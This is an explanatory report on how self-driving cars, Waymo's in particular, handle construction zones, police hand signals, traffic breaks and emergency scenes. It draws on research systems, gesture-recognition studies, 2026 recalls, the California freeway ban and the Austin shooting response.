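Liao and colleagues sorted the failures into eight patterns, such as overreacting to signs and getting confused by large work vehicles. Their remedy, REACT-Drive, is a library of corrections. For each past failure, a VLM picks the rules that apply, such as driving around the construction and then returning to the original lane, and writes a short program that marks the drivable area and chooses an end point. REACT-Drive keeps the program only if its end point lies on the road and close to where the human driver went. In a new scene, REACT-Drive searches for a similar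 failure and runs the stored program. If nothing is similar enough, the VLM plans the path as usual.

REACT-Drive's average error was 55 pixels, compared with 208 for a VLM the team had fine-tuned on construction zones, and its error at the end point was 102 pixels, compared with 384. (The paper's tables are inconsistent about which underlying model achieved this. With the other, the average error was 86 pixels.) The share of paths with a collision fell from 11% to 4%, but it was 3% for a version without the rules, so the rules seem to bring the path closer to the human driver's without reducing collisions. REACT-Drive also took 0.58 seconds per scene, compared with 17.9 for the fine-tuned model. At 65 mph, a car travels about 17 metres in 0.58 seconds and more than 500 metres in 17.9.

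Corrections for old failures helped somewhat with new ones when REACT-Drive was tested on turns through construction zones without any corrections for turns in its library. With corrections for only one other pattern, the end-point error was 703 pixels. With corrections for all seven other patterns, it fell to 275. This is mildly encouraging for efforts to fix rare failures one at a time, but the error was still about twice the 127 pixels measured in the main test, where the library did cover turns.

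Jiang and colleagues tried to improve the model's reasoning instead of correcting its output. They first ran separate vision programs on the *ROADWork* images to list the devices in each scene, with their positions and rough distances. A large model then used the list to write a short explanation of what the human driver had done, giving the decision followed by "because" and the main factors. The team used these explanations to train a smaller model to write a reason, choose one of five steering directions and then propose a path. In the last stage of training, they rewarded the model whenever its stated direction matched the curve of its path.

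They tested each version on 110 video clips that they had kept out of the training data.

| Version | Average path error (pixels) | Paths that hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no construction-zone training | 16.1 | 17.4% |
| Smaller model, no construction-zone training | 18.1 | 19.0% |
| Smaller model, trained on paths only | 12.1 | 14.7% |
| With written reasons | 11.9 | 12.3% |
| With reasons and a steering direction | 11.0 | 11.5% |
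| With the reward for matching direction and path | 10.7 | 7.0% |

Most of the improvement in path error came from training on construction zones. The reasoning stages did more to prevent collisions, cutting the share of paths that hit an obstacle from 14.7% to 7.0% in the best version. The list of detected devices, which was meant to tie the explanations to the scene, contributed little. Without it, the final model had a path error of 11.1 pixels and hit an obstacle on 7.8% of paths.

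These scores aren't comparable with REACT-Drive's because the two teams used different test scenes and path lengths. Both tests also share the weakness of using recorded images. If the model steers slightly too close to the cones, the next image still shows the human driver's view, so the error can't grow as it would on the road.

Sahu and colleagues let their network drive in CARLA, a driving simulator where its choices affected what happened next. They compared four systems on 211 routes. Their camera-and-lidar version had a driving score of 64.4 out of 100, against 59.3 for SimLingo, a much larger vision-language model, and 26.1 for TransFuser++, an older end-to-end planner. Sahu's version had 47 collisions to SimLingo's 71 and ran about 60 times faster, but it fully succeeded on only 34% of routes, slightly fewer than SimLingo's 37%. Planners also struggled in *Dash2Sim*, where the best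 one scored below 60 out of 100 in simulated construction zones.

The network in WZPlanner chose only the path. A separate program set the speed, normally about 20 mph, using its own lidar to keep enough room to stop. This is sensible on a city street, but it doesn't address the freeway problem, since a car at 65 mph needs roughly ten times as much distance to stop.

No one has reported using REACT-Drive, WorkDrive or WZPlanner to control a real car. Liao and colleagues describe an experiment with "a real vehicle", but it used 100 images from 15 construction zones, on which two of the researchers drew the correct paths by hand. REACT-Drive's average error there was 64 pixels, half that of GPT-4o.

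### Watching for workers and flaggers

A worker may step past the cones into the open lane to move a barrel, or stand behind a machine where neither the cameras nor the lidar can detect them. The car therefore has to keep checking for people after it has found a good path, and slow down enough to stop for someone it couldn't have seen earlier. The simulated zones in WZPlanner contain cones, barrels, panels, fences and barriers, but the listed objects don't include workers, so its scores are little evidence of how well a car would avoid hitting them.

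Some zones also have a flagger, a worker who directs traffic with a hand-held stop/slow sign. A flagger can override everything the car has worked out, for example by sending it into the oncoming lane to get around a closed one. Flaggers use gestures too, which raise the same problems as a police officer's.

### Waymo's recall in 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Five months later, its cars started driving into closures. Waymo described what happened in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars.

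The first six events took place in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. In each case, a Waymo drove past signs for a closed ramp and entered a planned freeway construction zone. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off the neighbouring lane and into lanes where crews were working. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Waymo told SFist (2026) that it was pausing to add "recent technical learnings" to its software, but did not name an incident.

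CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* includes a passenger's account of such an event, though it isn't clear whether his car was one of the seven. Elliot Slade told CBS that he and his fiancée were riding home to San Francisco in May when the lanes began to merge and cars were "all over the place". He could see construction signs and police lights ahead, and the car sped up. Police chased it until it left the highway.

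In its filing, Waymo gave two causes for the defect: the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it "inappropriately" ranked avoiding other freeway hazards above staying out of the zone. For Phoenix, Waymo cited only a failure to recognise the signs. For the Bay Area, it cited both causes, joined by "and/or", so outsiders can't tell how many of the seven cars detected the closure and drove into it anyway.

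The two causes need different fixes. Suppose a planner compares paths by adding up penalties, with 10 points for passing very close to a lorry and 6 for crossing a line of cones. If a lorry drifts towards the car, the planner will choose to cross the cones, and better cone detection won't change that. Raising the cone penalty to 1,000 would also be wrong, because the car might then hit the lorry rather than briefly cross the line. The planner needs to allow a brief swerve through the cones in an emergency without allowing the car to carry on at speed behind them. This example only illustrates how a ranking error can arise, because Waymo hasn't published how its planner weighs these factors.

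Waymo addressed both causes by improving recognition of freeway construction zones and changing how the software ranks them against other hazards. It also made the car slow down when it detects that it may already be inside a zone, which reduces the harm if the other two measures fail. Outside the software, the company took steps to keep cars out of planned closures and made more remote assistance available to any car that enters one.

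Waymo started installing the new software on 16 June and finished on 29 June. NHTSA's recall report dates the first return to freeways to 25 June. Passengers noticed later, as on 29 July Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, still described the return as beginning. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected it to reach the Bay Area within days.

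### After the fix

The repair lasted a little over three months in the Bay Area. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to self-driving companies, barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

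The DMV told KQED that the November incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. It also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, which Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban. It gave no timetable, and no resumption had been reported by early December.

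The 13 events in the recall and the three in November fell on just four days, with five cars failing on one day and seven on another. This is hard to reconcile with Waymo's description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". The most likely explanation is that cars running the same software met the same closure and made the same mistake, though the filing doesn't include the number of sites involved. Human drivers also misread closures, but they don't all make the same mistake at the same closure.

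If that explanation is right, the software failed at fewer closures than there were events, which is good news. In that case, Waymo could also have warned the whole fleet away from the site within minutes of the first failure, but only if the first car or someone monitoring it had detected the problem. The car would have had difficulty reporting the construction zone because it had failed to recognise it.

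### Comparing the risk with human drivers

Human drivers have a poor record in construction zones. Liao and colleagues cite figures showing that nearly 100,000 crashes a year in US construction zones injure more than 40,000 people. Sahu and colleagues cite federal statistics showing that 891 people died in these zones in 2022, including 742 drivers or passengers and 145 pedestrians or cyclists.

Waymo's cars have not killed anyone in these zones, but that doesn't show they are safer there than human drivers. The same federal statistics give a rate of about one construction-zone death per 4 billion miles of driving. At that rate, average human drivers would cause about 0.07 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles, so zero deaths would be the likely result for either. Incursions happen more often, so they are more informative, but there is no good human rate to compare them with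 because there is usually no record when a person strays behind the cones and leaves without hitting anything.

Liao and colleagues list earlier incidents of this kind. A Tesla on Autopilot went through a temporary barrier in 2017, and one of Cruise's robotaxis drove into a construction zone that was in use in 2023. Three people died in 2025 when a Xiaomi SU7 reached highway works without slowing down and crashed. The Tesla and the Xiaomi were using driver assistance, with a person supposed to be watching the road, so those incidents are weak evidence about how often a robotaxi would fail. The Xiaomi crash does show that reaching a closure at speed can be fatal.

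### Telling the car in advance

A road authority usually knows about planned roadworks days before the crew arrives. In the United States, authorities can publish these plans in a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx), which the Department of Transportation developed with road agencies and companies. Each entry in a feed gives the location of the works, the start and end times, and which lanes are open or closed. It can also record whether workers are present and whether the location and times are confirmed or only estimated. A robotaxi company can load the feed into its maps and route cars around a closure before their cameras detect it.

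A feed could prevent events like the six in Phoenix, since the closures were planned. If the car's map had shown the ramps as closed, the software could have chosen another route without reading any signs. The other events may be harder to prevent this way, because a planner can still swerve into a freeway lane that the map marks as closed if it ranks another hazard higher.

A feed is wrong if the crew starts late or moves down the road, and it misses urgent repairs such as a burst water main. Some authorities publish no feed. Connected devices such as arrow boards can fill some of these gaps by reporting their position and what they are displaying as soon as a crew switches them on, and WZDx includes a format for this data. But an emergency crew may have only a few cones and no connected equipment.

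A car should therefore treat a closure listed in a feed as a strong reason to stay out of the lane, even if it can't yet detect any cones. If the feed lists no closure, that is only a weak reason to think the lane is open, and the car still has to check the lane with its sensors.

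## Obeying police hand signals

A police officer's directions legally override traffic lights. California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to obey signals unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, gives an authorised official's instructions priority over lights, signs and road markings.

Before a car can follow a person's hand signal over the traffic light and its stored map, it has to find the person, decide whether they have authority, track their movements, classify the gesture and work out which vehicle it applies to. It has to keep checking after it stops or moves off, because the officer may change the instruction.

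### From a raised palm to a decision

Suppose a robotaxi is approaching a green light at 10 metres per second (about 22 mph) and is 40 metres from the stop line. An officer in the middle of the junction is holding up a palm towards it. If the car brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop. That leaves 15 metres, or a second and a half, to detect the officer and interpret the signal. If the software takes longer, the car will have to brake harder or stop inside the junction.

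Deciding whether a person in the road has authority to direct traffic is usually harder than detecting them, because a high-visibility vest could belong to an officer, a flagger, a cyclist or a car park attendant. The surroundings can provide more evidence, such as a police car with flashing lights nearby, or cross traffic driving through a red light, which suggests that somebody is waving it on.

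Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if the person waving a car through a red light isn't a police officer. A car should require stronger evidence to go than to stop, because entering a junction without permission is worse than waiting there needlessly. Suppose it is 99 times as bad. The car should then obey a wave through a red light only if the probability that the person is an officer is more than 99%. At a green light, it should stop for a raised palm if that probability is even 1%. The drawback is that almost anyone could stop a robotaxi by standing in front of it with a raised hand.

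To read the gesture, the software can estimate key points, which are the positions of joints such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists. These positions in a camera image depend on how far away the officer is standing, so the software has to correct for distance. *Gesture Matters* (Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat, 2026) does this by measuring each joint's position from the midpoint of the hips and dividing by the size of the torso. The same posture then produces roughly the same numbers whether the officer is 10 or 40 metres away.

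Key points record the positions of a person's joints but not their clothing. Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues (2020), in *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles*, count this as an advantage because software trained on a few people's joints can recognise the same gesture from anyone. But key points don't show a uniform, so another part of the system has to judge whether the person has the authority to direct traffic.

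Software can rarely interpret a gesture from a single set of key points. A hand at shoulder height may be a command to stop or one moment in a wave that means "come on", so the software needs a sequence of key points. It also has to know the local conventions, since official gestures differ from country to country.

The car must then work out whom the gesture is for. Wiederer and colleagues point out that a static posture can mean "stop" to a driver in front of the officer and "go" to a driver at the side. The difference in angle is much smaller between neighbouring lanes. If the lanes' centres are 3.5 metres apart, an officer 30 metres away sees them less than 7 degrees apart, and turning an outstretched arm from one to the other moves the hand by about 7 centimetres.

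Suppose the robotaxi obeys the officer's command to stop and waits at the line. A few seconds later, the officer turns slightly and waves on the left-turn lane beside it. The robotaxi's light is still green, the officer is waving in roughly its direction, and the car next to it has set off. It should still stay where it is, because the wave was for the other lane and the officer hasn't withdrawn the command to stop.

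While the car waits, the officer may lower the arm that stopped it, or a lorry may pass between them. Neither gives the car permission to go. The software therefore has to store "stopped by an officer" as a fact about the junction that remains true when the palm is no longer visible. When the officer faces the robotaxi and waves it on, it should go even if the light has turned red. It still has to give way to anyone in its path, and stop again if the officer's palm goes back up.

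Officers don't always signal when they stop directing traffic. One may walk back to the patrol car, after which the traffic lights apply again. To a robotaxi, this can look much the same as an officer disappearing behind a lorry. If the software cancels the officer's last command too soon, the car may drive into cross traffic, but if it never cancels the command, the car will block the junction. A reasonable compromise is to wait, watch whether other drivers are following the lights again, and ask for remote assistance if it is still unclear.

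### Tests of gesture recognition

When Wiederer and colleagues began their work, the large public driving datasets contained thousands of pedestrians but no traffic officers. The rules didn't allow them to stage scenes in real traffic, so they marked out junctions in a closed space with coloured discs. Five actors in motion-capture suits each directed imaginary cars through ten scenarios, repeating every scenario five times. This produced 250 recordings totalling 140 minutes, each a sequence of three-dimensional skeletons with 17 joints.

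The actors learned the standard European gestures but could improvise in later repetitions. They also added movements unrelated to traffic, such as looking at a watch or scratching their face, so that the software couldn't treat every raised hand as a command. The researchers labelled each moment as "stop", "go", "clear" or inactive from the viewpoint of each waiting car.

They trained eight kinds of neural network on four actors and tested them on the fifth. Their main results include F1 scores. The F1 score for "stop" is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the network's "stop" answers that are correct and *R* is the share of real "stop" gestures that it finds. A network therefore can't do well by answering "stop" every time.

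The best network scored 0.78. It processed each recording backwards as well as forwards, so it could use later movements to interpret earlier ones. A car cannot wait for those later movements because it has to react before the officer has finished signalling. A similar network that only ran forwards scored 0.69.

The best network labelled about 87% of moments correctly. At the study's rate of 20 labels per second, that is an average of two or three errors per second. Software could correct scattered errors by using the most common label from the last second or so. But successive skeletons are nearly identical, so a network that misreads a posture will probably keep misreading it, and the most common label will then be wrong too.

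Wiederer and colleagues also tested the software on five video sequences of someone directing real traffic at a T-junction. The software had to estimate the skeleton from camera images instead of receiving it from a motion-capture suit. The best F1 score fell to 0.62, and it varied by about 0.15 between training runs. Another network's score fell from 0.74 on the actors to 0.35. The drop is the most useful result in the paper, because police officers directing traffic don't wear motion-capture suits.

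Vision-language models might avoid the need for such special recordings. In *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) tested three such models without extra training on gestures. They filmed eight short videos of one actor making gestures such as "stop", "reverse", "follow" and "hail" against a white wall, one or two metres from the camera. The models had to choose the right gesture from nine options.

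Their F1 scores were 0.14, 0.17 and 0.39, compared with 0.70 for descriptions written by licensed drivers. The low scores partly reflect models that gave the same answer almost regardless of what the actor did. One chose "stop" for 56 of 62 segments and another chose "hail" for 53. The first model's score of 0.17 is what software would get by always answering "stop" if a third of the segments showed that gesture. (It would score 0.5 on "stop" and zero on everything else, and the average weights each gesture by how common it is.)

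The best model scored above 0.7 on both "stop" and "hail", but mistook "reverse" for "stop". That error is fairly harmless, since the car would stand still when the officer wanted it to back up. Reporting a gesture that nobody made could be worse. In an informal trial, Bossen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a street image of a girl walking with her arms at her sides, and it described her as raising an arm and waving or pointing.

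The test was harsh in that each segment lasted eight frames, about a quarter of a second, whereas gestures in the videos could last several seconds. Even the drivers' descriptions led to the wrong gesture more than a quarter of the time, although the drivers had seen the whole video and its title. The test was otherwise very easy, with good light, a plain background and nobody else in the picture. The models were small enough to run on a single graphics card and are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best models of late 2026 can do.

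Mahdi and colleagues also used key points, taken from 180 video clips of pedestrians gesturing outdoors. They sorted the clips into "stop", "go", "thank and greet" and no gesture. From the key points in each clip they calculated 76 numbers. Of these, 71 described posture, such as the average height of each hand, and five described how the hands moved. A random forest, an older method that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, then used the numbers to assign each clip to one of the four classes.

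The classifier labelled 83% of the test clips correctly using posture alone, 67% using movement alone, and 87% using both. It was weakest on "stop" gestures, which matter most for safety. Even with all 76 numbers, it recognised only 71% of them, partly because a hand raised to stop a car resembles a hand raised in thanks.

These percentages are consistent with a test of 54 clips, 17 of them showing "stop". If so, adding movement raised the number of "stop" clips recognized correctly from 10 to 12, which could easily be chance. The researchers also cropped each clip around one pedestrian and removed the frames before and after the gesture, whereas a robotaxi has to find the person and detect when the gesture begins.

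None of the three studies tested whether software could distinguish an officer from a bystander. Only Wiederer and colleagues included the gesture's addressee in their labels, and they calculated the viewpoints from precise motion-capture data. The studies therefore provide some evidence that software can classify a clear gesture, but very little about whether a car could identify whose gesture to obey.

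End-to-end training on ordinary driving has a different weakness, which Bossen and colleagues mention briefly. Officers often wave traffic forward while the light is green, and a recording of a driver moving off doesn't show whether the driver was responding to the officer or to the light. The network can reproduce the driver's behaviour by attending only to the light, and will then fail when an officer directs traffic against the light. Recordings of that situation are much more useful, but much rarer.

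### Hand signals on public roads

In 2019, Waymo published a video of one of its cars crossing an Arizona junction where the lights had failed and a police officer was directing traffic. The demonstration was impressive for the time, but it didn't show whether the car would obey an officer who contradicted a working light. In 2022, Waymo described how its software uses key points from camera and lidar data to interpret people's postures and gestures. In 2024, the German testing company TÜV SÜD confirmed on a closed course that Waymo's cars could respond to hand signals.

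Police in Austin, Texas, have said that self-driving cars obey traffic signals more than they obey officers. A car that detects traffic lights reliably but hand signals only sometimes would behave this way. The officers' accounts are weak evidence of how often the cars fail, because officers are more likely to remember a car that ignored them than the ones that stopped.

In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). NHTSA's notice describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped after first stopping for an officer's hand signal (界面新闻, *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车*, 2026). The recall came after a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily hid the officer (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes,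 Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

In the defect NHTSA describes, the car detects the officer, recognises the gesture and stops, but then fails to keep obeying the command. The most likely explanation is that the software went back to its usual rules once the officer was out of view, although the reports don't establish this. A better gesture classifier wouldn't fix such a fault, because there is no gesture to classify while the officer is hidden.

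Waymo's cars had already made a similar mistake with school buses, stopping correctly but leaving too soon, though the causes may differ. The cars moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo fixed the hand-signal fault before it filed the recall. 界面新闻 says the recall applies to software older than a 17 September update, while Claims Journal says the company completed the update on 6 November. Both dates could be right if Waymo released the new software in September and took seven weeks to install it across the fleet.

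On the same day, 19 November, Waymo filed a second recall for cars that enter closed freeway lanes. The notice lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, so the problem had returned well before California's ban. Waymo changed the software on 6 November so that its cars would encounter fewer closures, but three more drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall.

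The hand-signal recall mentions a single collision. A fleet of Waymo's size must meet officers directing traffic fairly often, so collisions of this kind are probably rare. But a robotaxi that creeps past an officer's raised palm into an empty junction has made the same mistake without hitting anything, and there may be no record of it.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

The most widely seen failure of 2026 involved a "traffic break" rather than hand signals. California Highway Patrol officers sometimes weave one or more patrol cars slowly across every lane of a freeway to hold back the vehicles behind, so that crews can remove debris or deal with a crash on the clear road ahead. Hogan recalls being confused on first encountering a traffic break, but slowing down and staying behind the police car anyway.

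In November, officers were holding traffic on northbound Interstate 280, near San Francisco, while crews cleared debris. A driverless Waymo reached the line of cars and tried to get around it. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a passenger in another car filmed the Waymo edging towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitating before the officers closed the gap. The Waymo then returned to the line. Rivers adds that it drove briefly on the shoulder.

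Accounts of the encounter differ. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, describes the car trying to speed past in the fast lane and then manoeuvring around an officer who swerved to block it, which sounds much more aggressive than edging and hesitating. Potter dates the encounter to 6 November, but Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, dates it to 10 November.

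A planner that treats patrol cars as ordinary slow vehicles would behave much like this. Two patrol cars can't fill four lanes, so at least two lanes always look open. Human drivers understand that the weaving closes all four, just as a row of cones closes the gaps between them. Software has to track each patrol car's path over several seconds, infer a moving barrier, and treat the empty lanes as closed.

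Flashing lights are a useful clue, but they aren't enough for a self-driving car to decide how to respond. On an ordinary road, a patrol car with its lights on may be parked beside a crash that other drivers can pass, or it may be trying to get through traffic. Barmann asks whether a Waymo recognises the police when their lights aren't flashing. The videos aren't enough to determine this, since a car could detect a police vehicle and still classify it as something to overtake.

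The California DMV cited the incident alongside the construction-zone entries when it announced its freeway ban (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). No one was hurt, and Hogan doubts the outcome would have been very bad even if the car had got through, because Waymos are good at avoiding collisions. But the people clearing debris believed the road behind them was closed, so they would have been relying on the car to avoid them.

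### How a car can pass a test and fail in the street

Waymo runs closed-course trials before it expands to new places, then tests in phases on public roads. It is sensible to test whether a car will stop for an officer on a closed course before trying it on a busy street, but a car can pass the closed-course trials and still fail in several ways.

A simple test leaves out some of the steps in obeying an officer. If the only person on the course is a uniformed officer facing the only car, the car can't mistake a bystander for the officer or obey a wave meant for another lane. The test measures little more than whether the car recognises the gesture and brakes. Suppose the full task has six steps and the car gets each one right 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, it will get all six right only 94% of the time, but it would pass a test of just two steps 98% of the time.

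The length of the test matters too. The defect in the November recall appeared only after the car had stopped, so a tester who ended each run at that point would have recorded a pass every time. To find the fault, the tester would have had to leave the car waiting at a green light and drive a lorry between it and the officer.

A small number of test runs can also miss a serious problem. A car that fails one encounter in 17 has about a 5% chance of passing 50 runs in a row. If one ride in a thousand involved an officer directing traffic, a fleet of these cars giving 500,000 rides a week would have 500 such encounters and fail about 30 of them.

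Officers in the street also gesture less clearly than testers. An officer directing traffic for an hour in the rain, with a torch in one hand, may reduce an official signal to a flick of the wrist. The fall in Wiederer and colleagues' scores from 0.78 to 0.62 suggests how much performance can drop outside staged recordings, even with the same few gestures.

TÜV SÜD's 2024 test of Waymo's cars also couldn't guarantee how later versions of the software would behave, and the recall covers versions in use until the autumn of 2026. Waymo may have introduced the fault after the test, or the fault may already have existed in a situation nobody tested. Either way, Waymo would need to repeat such tests whenever it makes a significant change to the software.

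Hogan expects engineers to solve these social problems as they come up, "recall by recall". That could work for hidden officers and traffic breaks, which happen often enough for engineers to recognise the pattern and stage it in a test. Waymo could recreate the Interstate 280 scene with two patrol cars and an empty road. But a test of hand signals would not have revealed the problem, because the officers gave their instruction by how they drove.

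## Keeping clear of emergency scenes

At a fire or a shooting, first responders (police, firefighters and ambulance crews) mostly want a self-driving car out of the way, whereas an officer directing traffic wants it to follow instructions. The car has to make room for emergency vehicles on their way to the scene and stay out of the scene itself. It can fail at either task without hitting anything, so crash statistics leave out most of these failures.

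### Making room for an ambulance

When an ambulance comes up behind a robotaxi on a city street, the car's microphones may pick up the siren before any camera has a view of the ambulance. But sound echoes off buildings, so the software may not be able to work out which street the siren is on. Pitch helps a little in telling whether the ambulance is approaching, because a siren moving at 20 metres per second sounds about 6% higher than a stationary one as it approaches and about 6% lower as it moves away. But sirens also sweep up and down in pitch, so growing loudness may be an easier clue.

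Once the car can see an ambulance, it can measure the ambulance's speed and direction. The car should pull over and stop for an approaching ambulance, but it should pass a parked one slowly or turn onto another road, even though both may have the same lights flashing. If it pulls over behind a parked ambulance, it may sit at the edge of a crash scene until somebody moves it. Software can't treat every stationary ambulance as parked, though, because one on its way to a call may be stuck in traffic.

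Where the car stops also matters. On a street 6 metres wide, a 2-metre-wide car that stops against the kerb leaves 4 metres, which is plenty for an ambulance. If the car stops in the middle, it leaves only 2 metres on each side, and the ambulance can't get past. Braking as soon as the software detects a siren is therefore a poor rule, even though it avoids collisions.

### Hoses, flares and smoke

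A fire hose lying flat is only a few centimetres high and could be mistaken for a painted line or a strip of tar. If the software ignores anything too low to damage the car, the car will drive over the hose, which may cut off the water to a firefighter inside a burning building. Smoke reflects some of a lidar's light, so it can look like a solid object and make the car stop for no reason. If engineers filter out such reflections, the car may drive into the smoke. A flare is a small bright light on the ground, and the software has to treat a row of them as a lane closure, as it would a row of cones.

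Companies have published little about how well their cars recognise emergency scenes, so most of the evidence comes from incidents. In January 2023, firefighters in San Francisco were putting out a fire on a pavement, with their engine in the middle of the street and all its emergency lights on. According to a report by the San Francisco Fire Department, a driverless Cruise car approached rapidly and stopped on top of the hose, between the engine and the crew. A crew member spoke to an operator over the car's intercom, and it took another five minutes to move the car.

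A Waymo did something similar in Austin in October 2025. Battalion chief Matt Holmes told a city meeting that the car entered a fire scene, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurised water, The Austin Chronicle reported. If the car was reversing to leave, the software may have detected that it was in the wrong place but missed the hose behind it.

Sometimes the car can't leave an emergency scene. In August 2025, a self-driving car was stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, California, and nobody could redirect it. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, according to Senator Dave Cortese's office in *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*.

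### How a geofence works

A geofence is a boundary on the car's map that the car must not cross. It can keep the car away from a fire even if the software wouldn't recognise a fire hose.

When officials in Austin expect many first responders at an incident, they email the self-driving companies through an alert service called Active911. They ask the companies to keep cars out of a circle with a radius of 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) for at least an hour, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*. Each company has to turn the message into a shape on its map and send it to the fleet. The planner in each car should treat the streets inside the circle as closed and plan a route around them, or a route out if the car is already inside.

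Every step in clearing the area takes time. Somebody has to decide that the incident is big enough and send the request while they have more urgent things to do. The company then has to notice the message and find the location. At 25 mph, a car needs about half a minute to drive 1,000 feet if the street ahead is clear. If the request takes three minutes, the company takes two and the cars take another two, the area is clear after seven minutes, and the first ambulances may well have arrived by then.

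The geofence's size also matters, because halving the radius cuts the area to a quarter. But a larger circle pushes more cars onto the surrounding streets, which ambulances also use. Even a perfect 1,000-foot geofence protects only the last 1,000 feet of an ambulance's route, so cars elsewhere still have to respond to the siren.

### The Austin shooting

The first emergency call about a shooting near Buford's, a beer garden on West Sixth Street in Austin, came in at 1:58 am on 1 March 2026. The gunman killed three people and injured 15, and he also died.

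About eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street, roughly a block and a half from Buford's, and blocked an ambulance, which took another route. A police officer got into the Waymo after about 30 seconds. While in contact with the company, the officer took nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving system and drive the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

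Minutes later, the fire department set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh streets. Firefighters reported four or five Waymos lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Police and firefighters used hand signals to direct the cars south for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars did not move until responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance.

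The traffic light must have turned green more than once, so a red light can't have been the only reason these cars stayed stopped. They may have detected people on foot or emergency vehicles ahead and waited for the road to clear. FOX 7 Austin describes a video of another Waymo that froze during the response because of all the foot traffic. Stopping at the edge of an emergency scene keeps a car out of it, but at Guadalupe, cars that stopped there were in the ambulances' route.

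The geofence came late and was too small. Roger Patterson, an ambulance service commander, said it was "significantly smaller than the 1,000-foot radius that we were expecting". The first Waymo was well within 1,000 feet of Buford's, since blocks in central Austin are less than 400 feet long. A geofence with that radius would therefore have covered the car, but the car would also have had to receive it in time to leave.

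City officials said the blockage on Nueces did not affect patient care. Captain Christa Stedman, a spokesperson for the ambulance service, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that first responders train for such situations and that this one "was resolved quickly without a significant impact to patient care". These assurances may not cover the ambulances that backed up at Guadalupe. Council member Paige Ellis objected that contacting remote assistance was a poor use of responders' time in an emergency.

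In its first statement, Waymo said it appreciated first responders' dedication and was committed to "continuous learning". It sent nobody to the council's public meeting on 29 April. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company said it had already answered officials' questions and given them "a detailed and confidential overview of the event", including planned improvements. Because the overview is confidential, outsiders can't check why the cars at Guadalupe ignored the hand signals or whether Waymo has fixed the cause.

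### Complaints that performance has slipped

Officials from Austin and San Francisco told NHTSA at a private meeting that Waymo's handling of emergencies had worsened. Wired reported on the meeting in April 2026, and Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* summarises it. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, described "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon". Officials also complained that it could take up to three minutes to reach someone at the company.

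A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 left Waymos stopped across the city at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports in *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services that day, and that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

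According to Jalopnik, Waymo responded that it had contacted San Francisco officials to set up clearer lines of communication. That could shorten the wait for help, but it wouldn't reduce how often the cars need it.

Carroll's claim is hard to test because a growing fleet will cause more incidents even if each car is improving, and nobody has published a rate per mile for blocked ambulances or ignored officers. However, she was describing problems that had improved and then returned, which growth alone doesn't explain. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police described a persistent problem, saying that self-driving cars had struggled with human traffic control since July 2023.

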